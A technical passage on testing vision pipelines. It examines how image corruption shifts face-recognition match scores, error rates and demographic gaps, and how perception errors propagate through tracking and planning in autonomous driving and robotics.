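The cosine similarity, s, is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated ones. If each embedding had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. Some products report the cosine distance, 1 − s, so a tester should check whether a high number means a good match or a bad one.

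A mated score comes from comparing two images of the same person, and a non-mated score comes from comparing images of two different people. In a search for an enrolled person, let m be the highest mated score, h the highest non-mated score and t the threshold.

- If the operator uses a threshold, the software returns the right person when m ≥ t, and at least one wrong person when h ≥ t.
- If the operator simply takes the top candidate, the right person comes first when m > h, and a wrong person comes first when h > m.

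In a mate-absent search, the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, so there is no mate score m and the top candidate is always wrong. Only a threshold above h, the highest non-mate score, keeps that candidate off the list. A larger gallery tends to raise h because it contains more people who might resemble the probe.

### How blur and low resolution move the scores

As resolution falls, mated scores drop towards the non-mated ones. King's slides (2023) describe a study in which he, Aman Bhatta and two other colleagues blurred and shrank police mugshots from a research collection called MORPH, then searched for them among sharp mugshots with three matchers, ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace. With all three, the mated scores fell while the non-mated scores hardly moved, probably because blur removes the details that two photographs of one person share, while photographs of two different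 people have little similarity to lose. The mated scores fell even with AdaFace and MagFace, which take image quality into account during training.

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) calculated the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error at each level of probe quality. It averaged 0.488 for the original mugshots, 0.371 for faces reduced to 18 × 18 pixels and 0.316 for those reduced to 14 × 14. A threshold set on good photographs will therefore be much too high for bad ones.

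Poor image quality can sometimes raise non-mated scores. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low Resolution Face Recognition* (Chai, 2023) reports that some very small faces end up close to a cluster of unrecognisable faces in the embedding space. Images of two different people could get a high score if both are close to this cluster, so a poor gallery photograph may be a greater risk when the probe is also poor.

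Overexposure is another exception. Grother (2021) gives it as an example of a quality problem that causes some false matches, and an earlier set of Grother's slides describes anecdotal reports that algorithms falsely match saturated images. Testers should therefore report exposure faults separately from blur, because averaging the two could hide both a rise in false matches from overexposure and a rise in misses from blur.

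Ageing also lowers mated scores whatever the image quality, according to the earlier slides. If a tester compares a new still with a 15-year-old licence photo, ageing will cause some of the drop in score that seems to come from the camera.

### Twenty corruptions in OODFace

In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 19 face recognition models and three commercial services. They used 20 corruptions, each at five severity levels, in five families:

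- Lighting and weather: brightness, contrast, saturation, fog and snow
- Sensor: defocus, colour shift and pixelation
- Movement: motion blur, zoom blur and facial distortion
- Data and processing: five kinds of noise, and JPEG compression
- Occlusion: random blocks, frost and spatter

The main test uses 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older collection of celebrity pictures. The model decides whether each pair shows the same person. Half the pairs do, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three models, averaged over the five levels.

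| Corruption | ArcFace | AdaFace | TopoFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Colour shift | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| JPEG compression | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Pixelation | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Motion blur | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.2 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| Fog | 92.6 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 88.9 | 87.1 | 70.7 |
| Defocus | 88.3 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 20 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 |

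Defocus, which Kang and colleagues class as a sensor corruption, lowered the scores of 18 of the 19 models by at least 10 percentage points. They call the effect of sensor corruptions negligible for most models, which is true of colour shift and largely true of pixelation. Their sensor family leaves out noise, which did the most damage and often comes from the sensor. An assessor who read only the names of the corruption families could easily conclude that a noisy or badly focused camera is safe for face recognition.

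They also report that accuracy on corrupted images has little to do with clean accuracy, but their averages suggest a closer link. The correlation is about 0.77 across the 19 models, or about 0.6 without the two with the lowest clean scores. Clean accuracy is still little help in choosing a model, because the other 17 all scored between 99.1% and 99.8%. TopoFR beat ArcFace by 0.3 points on clean images but scored 2.7 points lower on corrupted ones. Model size didn't help either. MobileFace, with 1.2 million parameters, averaged 91.5% under corruption, and a ResNet50 model with 40 million averaged 91.2%.

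The commercial services often found no face at all. Under Gaussian noise, Aliyun's service rejected 90% of the samples, iFLYTEK's 72% and Tencent's 49%. Aliyun's was right on 99% of the samples it accepted, but on only 10% of all samples if rejections count as errors. A rejection is a failure for someone locked out of a building but may be the best possible result in a police search, so testers should report rejections separately from accuracy.

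The researchers located and aligned every face before adding the corruption, so the 19 open models never had to find a face themselves. Their scores therefore overstate how well a complete system would perform, since it has to find the face in the corrupted image.

### Synthetic corruption and real small faces

In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) compared artificially shrunken faces with faces that were small when the camera recorded them. They trained versions of EdgeFace-S, a compact model for small devices, on full-size faces and on faces reduced to various sizes. They tested these versions on pairs of artificially shrunken faces and on TinyFace, a set of real low-resolution faces with a gallery of about 157,000 images.

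| Training images | Accuracy on shrunken pairs | Right person first on TinyFace |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 78.9% | 59.7% |
| Reduced to 56 pixels | 80.3% | 61.4% |
| Reduced to 28 pixels | 80.7% | 57.2% |

The version trained at 28 pixels was the best of the three on artificially shrunk images and the worst on real ones. Luevano and colleagues attribute this mainly to the artificial shrinking, which doesn't reproduce the blur, noise and compression of a real distant camera. However, the reversal also depends partly on how the software aligned the faces. With a simpler alignment method, the 28-pixel version beat the full-size version on TinyFace by 1.2 points. Changing the alignment method alone raised the full-size version's result from 54.5% to 59.7%, more than any change in training did. Comparing two matchers is therefore fair only if both receive faces from the same alignment step,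 or if the tester is comparing complete products.

Tests on computer-generated faces can also overstate how well software recognizes real ones. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) gave software a face to identify (the probe) and a line-up of the right person and the five most similar decoys. ArcFace picked the right person in 95.6% of line-ups of generated faces but only 82.7% of line-ups of real ones. FaceNet, an older model, scored 75.5% on generated faces and 73.1% on real ones. The choice of decoys mattered even more, since FaceNet's score on generated faces rose to 94.9% when the decoys looked less like the probe.

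Norman and colleagues suggest calibrating the test by adjusting the strength of each corruption until generated faces give the same accuracy as real ones. This makes generated faces more useful for detailed experiments, but it requires real test images, and the adjustment may not work for another matcher.

NIST's August 2025 report covers software that detects specific defects in face images, such as a turned head, but does not measure how often a search goes wrong. Commercial matchers may be more robust than research models. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value extremely limited for its biometrics use cases* reports that 16 of them accurately matched faces that a standard quality score rated very low. The images came from the US Department of Homeland Security's own uses, so the result may not apply to a still from a car park.

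### Two opposite findings about false positives

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found that false positives were most common when images were close to their original quality. As blur increased or resolution fell, false positives became rarer and false negatives more common. Bhatta and colleagues, by contrast, found that blur and low resolution can increase the false positive identification rate. With ArcFace, the rate for women exceeded 1% at the strongest blur and 10% for faces reduced to 28 × 28 pixels.

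Both studies used ArcFace, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Cuellar and colleagues | Bhatta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Computer-generated | Real mugshots |
| Gallery | 167 faces | Mugshots from MORPH |
| People searched for | 83 enrolled, 84 not enrolled | All enrolled |
| Decision rule | Every face above a fixed threshold | Top candidate, no threshold |
| False positive | A wrong face above the threshold | A wrong face in first place |

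The decision rule explains most of the disagreement. Suppose a sharp probe of an enrolled person has a mated score of 0.70 and a highest non-mated score of 0.35, and blur lowers these to 0.30 and 0.33. With a threshold of 0.50, the software finds the right person from the sharp probe and returns nobody for the blurred one, which is a false negative. Without a threshold, the same scores put a stranger in first place for the blurred probe, because 0.33 is higher than 0.30. Bhatta and colleagues count that as a false positive.

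The mugshot study also uses "false positive identification rate" (FPIR) differently from the usual definition, which covers only searches for people who are not enrolled. In NIST's terms, a search that ranks a stranger above the enrolled person is a miss at rank one. The study's 10% is therefore not comparable with the National Physical Laboratory's FPIR figures.

Gallery size probably widened the gap. A gallery of 167 faces may contain nobody else who looks much like the probe, so the mated score can fall a long way before another person's score exceeds it. Pangelinan and colleagues showed the effect by enlarging a gallery from 2,500 to 12,500 people. With 14 × 14 probes of enrolled people, the share of searches in which ten matchers all ranked the same person first fell from 46% to 33%.

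The generated faces could also have produced extra false positives on sharp images. Cuellar and colleagues made them with StyleGAN3, a face generator, at a setting that pulls each face towards an average one, so different identities in their gallery may look more alike than real people do.

They found that false positives were much rarer than false negatives, by a factor of about 20 at the peaks, but their formula appears to count each of the 167 comparisons in a search separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per comparison, about 15% of searches would return at least one wrong face. They also argue that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, citing a false positive rate of 0.0001%, or one in a million comparisons, on good images. At that rate, a single search of a gallery the size of Detroit's, which has 49 million images, would return about 49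 wrong faces.

Mugshot tests by Pangelinan and colleagues also support the main finding for fixed thresholds. A threshold tuned on good images falsely flagged 0.2% of people who were not enrolled when the probes were sharp, and almost none when the probes were blurred or small. But Cuellar and colleagues themselves found exceptions, with many false positives at low contrast or high brightness, in line with Grother's warning about overexposure.

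When an operator uses a fixed threshold, blur will mostly cause the system to miss people. Operators who always look at the top candidates, as police often do in searches, face a greater risk of naming the wrong person, because blur will put more strangers at the top of the list.

### Differences by race and sex

With a fixed threshold, Cuellar and colleagues found higher false positive rates for Black people, especially Black women, in many of the conditions, and often the lowest rates for White men. These gaps narrowed as the images got worse. False negatives were generally more common for Asian and Black women, and those gaps widened as the images degraded.

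Bhatta and colleagues found that under heavy blur or low resolution, the top match was more often someone else for women than for men, and this gap was much larger than the one between African-American and Caucasian people. Both studies found worse results for women on bad images, but they count different errors, so comparing them can't show whether race or sex matters more.

The test by Luevano and colleagues includes false match rates for four groups at a fixed threshold. These are the results for the version trained on full-size faces:

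| Group | Full-size test images | 56 pixels | 28 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 0.74% | 0.77% | 0.33% |
| Asian | 0.27% | 0.43% | 0.13% |
| Caucasian | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Indian | 0.37% | 0.23% | 0.13% |

Between full size and 28 pixels, the gap in false match rate between the African and Caucasian groups shrank from 0.67 to 0.33 percentage points. But the African group still had about ten false matches in roughly 3,000 comparisons, and the Caucasian group had none. All the remaining false matches were in the three non-Caucasian groups, so reporting only the gap in percentage points would wrongly suggest that low resolution had made the software fairer. At 14 pixels and below, the software rejected more than 90% of same-person pairs, so Luevano and colleagues did not compare the groups at those sizes.

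The size of the racial gap in accuracy also depends on the matcher. In the line-up test with undegraded generated faces, FaceNet correctly identified 81% of White people and 76% of Black people, while ArcFace correctly identified 97% and 96%. The test included only 208 Black people, so even FaceNet's gap could be due to chance.

The demographic makeup of the gallery also affects the risk of a false match. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) found that false matches between members of the same demographic group were about ten times as likely as false matches across groups. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within a group and 1 in a million across groups, and a gallery holds 9,000 men and 1,000 women. A search for a man who is not enrolled then gives 0.091 false matches on average, and a search for a woman who is not enrolled gives 0.019. The man's risk is almost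 five times as high, even though the software's error rates are the same for both sexes. If the gallery contained mostly women, women would have the higher risk.

Bhatta and colleagues therefore recommend comparing groups with the same number of people and the same number of images per person. This isolates the matcher's behaviour, but an assessor needs to test with the operator's real gallery too, because its imbalance will also affect the results people experience.

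### Requiring ten matchers to agree

No single threshold suits both sharp and blurred probes, so Pangelinan and colleagues tested a rule that doesn't use a threshold. They ran the same search with ten matchers and treated the person as enrolled only if all ten ranked the same identity first. The idea is that an enrolled person's own photograph should rank first every time, whereas different matchers will tend to pick different lookalikes for a stranger.

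The study used mugshots of Black men, with 2,123 people as probes. Five galleries held between 2,500 and 12,500 people, with two images each. Four others held 12,926 people, with one, two, three or four images each. The probes came in four qualities: the original, a moderate blur, a face of 18 × 18 pixels (about 6 pixels between the pupils) and a face of 14 × 14 pixels (about 5). Testing each probe quality against each gallery gave 36 scenarios.

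They compared the agreement rule with a fixed threshold of 0.495, tuned on original images, and with an ideal threshold retuned for every scenario. No operator could set the ideal threshold, because that requires knowing in advance which people are enrolled, but it gives the best result possible with any threshold on these scores.

The table gives results for the gallery of 12,926 people with two images each. The first figure in each cell is the share of enrolled people the rule flags as enrolled, and the second is the share of unenrolled people it wrongly flags.

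| Probe | Fixed threshold | Ideal threshold | All ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 100% / 6.1% |
| Moderate blur | 33.0% / 0.0% | 91.1% / 9.0% | 86.3% / 2.7% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% / 0.0% | 89.5% / 10.8% | 84.2% / 3.3% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% / 0.0% | 64.4% / 34.9% | 33.0% / 1.6% |

With the fixed threshold, the software found only 0.6% to 1.7% of the enrolled people across the nine galleries when faces were smallest. Its overall accuracy was still about 50%, the same as always answering "not enrolled", because half the people were not enrolled and it rejected nearly everyone.

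At 14 × 14 pixels, requiring all ten matchers to agree identified between 27.7% and 46.3% of the enrolled people. When the matchers agreed, they chose the right person 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the ideal threshold. These percentages exclude searches for people who are not enrolled, so they overstate how far an investigator could trust a name.

On sharp images, agreement among the ten matchers did worse than a fixed threshold, wrongly flagging 6.1% of unenrolled people, about 30 times as many. The paper attributes this to matchers disagreeing, but the error occurs when all ten agree on the same stranger. A sharp probe probably has a clear lookalike in the gallery that every matcher finds, while a blurred one weakly resembles several people, so each matcher picks a different one. An operator could use a threshold for good probes and agreement for poor ones, although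 the researchers did not test that combination.

The number of matchers controls the balance between the two errors. With two matchers and 14 × 14 probes, requiring agreement identified 52% to 69% of enrolled people but wrongly flagged about 24% to 29% of unenrolled people. Adding matchers reduced the false flags but increased the misses. The operator can also relax the rule by allowing two or three different names among the ten. But the smallest probes of enrolled people produced 2.5 to 3.6 different names on average, and sharp probes of unenrolled people produced about four, so a limit chosen for one image quality will cause more errors at another.

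The test covered only Black men, so it cannot show whether agreement reduces differences between groups, although the same team reported smaller differences in an earlier study. All ten matchers were versions of AdaFace that differed only in their random starting values. More varied matchers might agree less often on a stranger or on the right person. Each probe had only one artificial fault, while a real still may combine blur, poor light and a turned head.

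The largest gallery was also small by police standards. NIST has tested software on a gallery of about 12 million people, nearly a thousand times as many. A gallery of that size is more likely to include someone who looks so much like an unenrolled person that all ten matchers return the same wrong name. The rule's low false flag rate could therefore rise in practice, and this would need testing before an agency relied on the rule.

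### What a test report must state

**Probe quality.** The report should give the number of pixels between the pupils and the strength of any blur, noise or compression. A label such as "low resolution" is too vague, because in the agreement test, reducing this distance from 6 pixels to 5 cut the share of enrolled people found from 84% to 33%. The report should also state whether the faults are real or artificial, how the software aligned the faces, and how many probes it rejected because it found no face.

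The reader needs to know how many people are in the gallery, how many images there are of each person, the quality and age of those images, and the mix of sexes and ethnic groups. Error rates for each group should come with the number of people tested, and with both the difference and the ratio between groups.

Testers should report the decision rule they used, meaning the exact threshold and how they chose it, the length of the candidate list, or both. A threshold tuned on the test images will give lower error rates on those images than it would in use. Testers should also state whether each error rate counts comparisons or searches, and whether ranking a wrong person above the correct, enrolled person counts as a false positive or a miss.

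The chance that a returned name is right depends heavily on the share of mate-absent searches, which are searches for people who are not in the gallery. FNIR and FPIR do not depend on this share, because FNIR is measured only on searches for enrolled people and FPIR only on mate-absent searches. The table applies the results for the 12,926-person gallery to 1,000 searches, assuming that agreement names the right person for 98% of the enrolled people it flags at 14 × 14 pixels.

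| Probe and rule | Right names if 500 people are enrolled | Right names if 100 people are enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Original, fixed threshold | 499 of 500 | 100 of 102 |
| Original, all ten agree | 500 of 531 | 100 of 155 |
| 14 × 14 pixels, all ten agree | 162 of 173 | 32 of 47 |

For the smallest faces, about 94% of the names are right when half the people are enrolled, but only about 68% are right when a tenth are enrolled.

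The same problem affects a method in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), which looks at where the top candidate's other photographs rank in the results. For mugshot-quality images, when another photograph of the top candidate ranked second, the person in the probe was enrolled about 85% of the time. But the test searched for each probe once with the person enrolled and once without, so the person was enrolled in half the searches. If the person were enrolled in only a tenth of searches, the 85% would fall to about 39%.

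A police force rarely knows what share of the people it searches for are enrolled in the database. The report should therefore calculate results for several plausible shares, including one where most are not enrolled.

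## Tracing errors from one stage to the next

A car brakes or a police force makes an arrest based on the output of the pipeline's last stage. A detector's mAP or a matcher's error rate measures only one stage, so the assessor has to follow each error through the stages after it. A later stage can absorb an error, pass it on, amplify it or hide it.

### What a later stage can do with an error

A stage absorbs an error when its own output stays correct, as when a tracker fills in a pedestrian's position for one missed frame. *RESBev* (2026) describes an add-on that uses earlier frames to rebuild corrupted features in driving models that map the road from above. Errors could build up because each rebuilt frame helps rebuild the next, but accuracy stayed stable over 50 corrupted frames in a row. That result covers only types of corruption used in the add-on's training.

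How much error a stage can tolerate depends on its task. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026) reports that randomly deleting half of the object detections from the records of a driving-video search system lowered its top-ten accuracy only from 73.2% to 70.2%. A search can succeed if the object is detected in only some of the frames, but a car that detects a pedestrian in only half of them may brake too late.

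A stage passes an error on when its output is wrong by about as much as its input. If a detector places a cyclist half a metre too far left, a tracker that relies on that position will make the same error.

A later stage can amplify a small error from an earlier one. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road estimates distance from the angle at which it sees the base of an object. For a car 50 metres away, an angle error of 0.2 degrees can raise the estimate to 56.6 metres. A second error of 0.2 degrees in the same direction raises it to 65.2 metres, adding more than the first. For a car 10 metres away, the first error would add only about 0.24 metres. *System-Level Error Propagation and Tail-Risk Amplification in Reference-Based Robotic Navigation* (2026) reports a similar effect in robots, where installation errors and perception noise interacted rather than simply adding up. Mean accuracy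 did not reflect the rare, large errors that resulted.

An error is hidden when it leaves the later stage's score almost unchanged. *Li-ViP3D++* includes a test of ViP3D, an earlier camera-only model that detects road users and predicts their paths. When images were reduced from 1600 × 900 pixels to 900 × 544, the model's average path error rose only from 1.52 to 1.54 metres. But recall fell from 0.469 to 0.403, and a combined score that also penalises missed road users and false detections fell from 0.236 to 0.148. The path error barely reflects road users the model never found, so an assessor looking only at that figure would conclude that lower resolution did no harm.

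### Why multiplying accuracies misleads

Multiplying the accuracies of a pipeline's stages gives its overall reliability only if the stages fail independently. In that case, three stages that are each right 90% of the time would give a correct result 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. But if all the failures come from the same foggy tenth of a journey, the pipeline works 90% of the time overall, not 73%, and never works in fog.

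With backup sensors, the same mistake makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose each of two cameras misses a pedestrian 2% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in fog, and fog is present 10% of the time. Each camera's average miss rate is 7.8%, and squaring it suggests that both will miss the pedestrian only 0.6% of the time. The correct calculation treats the two conditions separately:

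0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 3.6%

Common-cause failure makes a double miss six times as likely as predicted by the simple calculation. In fog the chance is 36%, and even that may be too low, because a thick patch of fog will often block the view of both cameras at once.

A safety monitor can share a fault with the system it checks. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose camera shifts after an impact, making an obstacle seem farther from the planned path than it is. The robot sets off too close to the obstacle. As it turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and later plans rely on the earlier, wrong position. A collision monitor that uses the same position may approve the path. A proximity sensor on a separate mount could trigger a stop if it covers the right area and reacts in time.

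Comparing predictions with one another has a similar weakness. *REDACT* (2026), a paper on legged robots, describes a check that flags predictions that disagree with the median of the others. The number of flags distinguished clean frames from frames with simulated vines in front of the camera with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But corruption across the whole image may shift the median along with the individual predictions, leaving less disagreement to detect.

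### Corrupting one stage and then the whole image

The basic way to locate a weakness is to corrupt the input of one stage while the earlier stages work from clean images, then corrupt the whole image so that every stage is affected. The difference between the two drops in performance roughly measures how much the earlier stages contribute to the error.

In *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images*, Fischer, Zhang and Ilg (2025) tested how image corruption affects software that estimates the position, size and orientation of household objects such as mugs and laptops. They used eight corruptions, two each of noise, blur, digital damage and weather. Three of the methods they tested have two stages. A detector, Mask R-CNN, finds each object and crops it from the image, then a second model estimates the object's pose from the crop. Their own method does both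 jobs in a single stage.

The table shows the average loss relative to clean images, calculated from their results on 11 measures.

| Method | Only the crop corrupted | Whole image corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| OLD-Net | 26.4% | 37.5% |
| LaPose | 18.1% | 25.8% |
| DMSR | 10.5% | 19.9% |
| Single-stage method | No separate crop | 14.1% |

Fischer and colleagues summarise the result as a 14% loss for their method against 19% to 37% for the others. Those figures all describe corruption of the whole image, so they don't measure the robustness of the pose models alone. DMSR's pose model lost only about 10% when the detector had clean images. Corrupting the detector's input as well added 8 to 11 percentage points to each two-stage method's loss. In their example images, the detector missed a laptop entirely under elastic distortion, so the pose model could not estimate the laptop's pose.

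In fog, however, LaPose beat the single-stage method on 8 of the 11 measures, so the average result does not show that a single stage is safer in every condition.

The JPEG results point to a problem with the test. On one of the main overlap measures, all three two-stage methods scored slightly lower with only the crop corrupted than with the whole image corrupted. Giving the detector a clean image should not make the result worse. JPEG compression probably damaged the small crop more than the full frame. A safer procedure is to corrupt the full image once, then cut out the crop using the box the detector drew on the clean image, so that both tests give the pose model equally damaged pixels.

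A third run uses a corrupted image for the detector and a clean crop for the second model. If the combined loss is much larger than the sum of the two separate losses, the stages are making each other's errors worse.

### How missed detections delay a tracker

Trackers often wait for several detections before they report an object, which prevents a single false detection from causing the car to brake. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row, and the detector finds a stopped car in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. A miss resets the count to zero, so the average wait in frames is

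(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

In clear conditions, with a detection rate p of 0.95, the tracker takes 3.3 frames to report an obstacle. If fog lowers p to 0.60, a drop of little more than a third, the delay almost triples to 9.1 frames. At 10 frames a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 10 metres during the delay in clear air and about 27 metres in fog.

The average does not show the worst cases. When p = 0.60, in about 7% of cases the tracker has still not reported the obstacle after 20 frames, and the car has by then travelled 60 metres.

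Misses often come in runs, for example while the car is behind a smear on the windshield. Suppose the detector has a 96% chance of finding the car in a given frame if it found it in the previous one, but only a 6% chance if it missed it. Its overall detection rate is still 60%, and an average run of misses lasts about 17 frames.

| Pattern of misses | Average wait | Reported after 3 frames | Not reported after 20 frames |
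|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.1 frames | 22% | 7% |
| In long runs | 11.2 frames | 55% | 17% |

Most obstacles are now detected sooner, but the share with a dangerous delay more than doubles. Runs of misses do not always increase the average wait. If they last about 7 frames and the overall rate stays at 60%, the average falls to 7.6 frames, because detections come in runs too.

Runs of misses also affect objects that the tracker already follows. Suppose it drops an object after five misses in a row. The chance that any given five consecutive frames are all misses is 1% when misses are independent and 31% in the example with long runs. After the tracker dropped the object, the car would have to wait for three new detections.

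A detection rate measured on separate images is therefore not enough to predict a tracker's delay. The assessor needs the sequence of hits and misses from realistically corrupted video. If only recorded detections are available, a useful substitute is to delete some of them, as *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* does at random in one test and in unbroken blocks in another.

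### A model of how errors spread over time

In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model this spread statistically. They distinguish primary errors, which a module makes even with good input, from propagated errors, which a bad input triggers. For a module with one earlier stage feeding it, the error rate at time t is

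rate(t) = λ + sum over earlier upstream errors of α × e^(−β × time since that error)

Here λ is the module's own error rate, α is the immediate effect of an upstream error, and β is how quickly the effect fades as new data arrives. Suppose λ is 0.5 errors per second, α is 0.3 and β is 0.6. An upstream error raises the rate to 0.8 at once, and the rate falls to 0.59 after two seconds. Over time, the upstream error causes α/β, or 0.5, extra errors on average. If the module makes an error at the two-second mark, the chance that the upstream error caused it is 0.09 / 0.59, or about 15%.

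Real system logs don't include labels for which errors are primary and which are propagated, so the method has to estimate the probability of each while it fits the model. To save computing time, Pan and colleagues split the log into windows and ignore effects that cross between them. If the windows are too short, the method underestimates propagation. In one simulation, it estimated α at 0.25 when the true value was 0.30, and it overestimated the module's own error rate to compensate.

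They then tested the model in a driving simulator, where a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector feed a module that locates objects. They made the detectors miss objects at rates taken from earlier studies of bad weather.

| Simulated weather | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% |
| Snow | 40% | 25% |
| Rain | 55% | 50% |
| Fog | 60% | 60% |

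Each scenario had 30 runs of 200 seconds. The model learned from the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. When the bad weather lasted throughout the run, the model did about as well as three standard reliability models that do not account for propagation. When errors occurred only between 50 and 100 seconds and after 150 seconds, it was clearly more accurate. The standard models assume a constant or smoothly changing error rate, which suits steady rain better than spells of fog.

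The model assumes that parallel modules fail independently once the weather is known. But real fog varies in thickness, so two detectors may still fail at the same time. An injection test that makes them fail separately cannot reveal this. The experiment also started with missed detections rather than corrupted images. Its most useful lesson for planning an assessment is to record the time of every error at every stage, because separate totals for each module cannot show which errors followed others.

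### Testing a planner with imitated errors

A perception error model is a program that imitates a detector's mistakes. It takes the true positions of the objects in a scene and returns a list of objects the detector might have reported, with some missing, displaced or duplicated. Engineers can then test a planner on many possible mistakes without generating an image for each one.

Simple error models add random noise to each object separately, so they fail to reproduce mistakes that affect several objects together, such as detecting a whole row of parked cars as facing the wrong way. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) built a neural network that uses the whole scene and its map, and can also add objects that aren't there. They trained versions of it to imitate three camera-based detectors, DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR, on real street recordings. It reproduced the detectors'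 precision, position errors and speed errors more closely than the simpler models did.

The network's internal settings determine which pattern of mistakes it produces. Hanselmann and colleagues searched these settings for patterns that would make a planner cause a collision. They limited the search to one, two or three standard deviations from the typical pattern, to stay close to patterns to which the network assigns a high probability.

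| Imitated detector | Typical errors | Worst within 1 | Worst within 2 | Worst within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The figures are the share of scenes in which the planned path hits something within three seconds. BEVFormer had the largest increase, 85%. The errors that caused these collisions were no larger than the detector's ordinary ones, and some were smaller. These errors often made the planner brake suddenly or accelerate while in stationary traffic. A check on the average size of perception errors would therefore have missed the danger.

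The search targeted harmful mistakes, so the 6.20% is not a forecast for a real car. The planner was a simple one that imitates human driving, and other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the planner did. The error model learned from ordinary recordings. To study fog or a dirty lens, an assessor would have to train it on the detector's output for images with those faults, then check that it still imitates the detector equally well.

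### Weighing an error by its effect on the plan

Some measures score a perception error by what it does to the planner's choice. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, proposed one for planners that assign a value, or utility, to each possible action and choose the highest. Let a* be the best action given the true scene and a an alternative. The score is the lowest value, over all alternatives, of

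[U(a*) − U(a)] with the perceived scene − [U(a*) − U(a)] with the true scene

where U is the expected utility. A score of zero means that the error did not weaken the planner's preference for the best action. The more negative the score, the more harmful the error.

In their example, a car 2 metres wide is on a road 6 metres wide, with a traffic cone ahead. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the cone is out of the way and −10 if the car would hit it, while braking hard has a utility of −5. The cone is 2 to 3 metres left of the car's centre line, so driving on is better by 5 points. If the perception system places the cone 2 metres too far right, the car appears certain to hit it and braking looks better by 5 points. The score is then −5 − 5 = −10. If the error is 5 metres, the cone appears safely on the other side of the road, so the preference does not change and the score is 0. By a standard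 position measure, the 5-metre error would be worse.

In another test, they deleted a stationary obstacle in front of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, with a stopping distance of about 30 metres. Two existing measures rated the nearest missed obstacle as the most serious. The new measure gave the worst score to a miss at 30 metres, because the car could just have avoided that obstacle but would have hit one at 20 or 25 metres even after detecting it. This ranking is reasonable if the only aim is to avoid a collision. However, if the stopping distance includes about 5 metres of delay, braking for an obstacle at 20 metres would cut the impact speed from 14 to about 9 metres per second. An assessor should check that the planner's utility scores a slower impact as better than a faster one.

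The new measure also detects errors that leave the car's route almost unchanged. In one recorded scene, a false detection changed the planned path only slightly but caused an extremely abrupt change in acceleration. An earlier measure, PKL, which compares planned paths, rated this error minor. Li and Yang then showed ten drivers 258 pairs of scenes on which the measures disagreed. The drivers agreed with the new measure over PKL in 61% of cases and over the standard nuScenes detection score in 82%.

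These scores apply only to the planner that produced them. A car with stronger brakes had a stopping distance of about 20 metres, so different errors would be critical for it. After changing the planner, the assessor has to recalculate the scores. The assessor should also keep reporting ordinary recall beside them in case the planner's values are wrong.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

A modular system makes errors easier to trace. An assessor can replace the detector's output with the correct boxes, and if the car then drives safely, the detector was at fault. Engineers can also improve one module without retraining the rest. But a tracker that receives only a position and a speed lacks other information, such as whether the box came from three blurred pixels or whether the car ahead had its indicator on.

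An end-to-end system can carry such clues through to the final decision, and training can make its later layers robust to errors from the earlier ones. The assessor can still corrupt the input and measure how well the system drives, but the cause of a failure is harder to find if there is no object list to correct.

A modular system can limit the loss of information by passing uncertainty from one stage to the next. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two pipelines that passed on different amounts of uncertainty about the type of each object. The one that passed on uncertainty from perception handled complex simulated traffic better. The benefit depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. A detector that remains 95% confident in fog but is right only 60% of the time will give the planner the wrong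 probabilities.

There is little direct evidence on whether modular or end-to-end pipelines handle corruption better. *Li-ViP3D++* reports a combined detection-and-prediction score of 0.191 for a traditional modular pipeline and 0.236 for the end-to-end ViP3D on normal images, but gives no reduced-resolution result for the modular pipeline. At the lower resolution, ViP3D lost 37% of its score, while Li-ViP3D++, an end-to-end model that also uses lidar, lost 6%. Because both models are end-to-end, the smaller loss probably owes more to lidar and the way the model combines it with camera images than to the end-to-end design.

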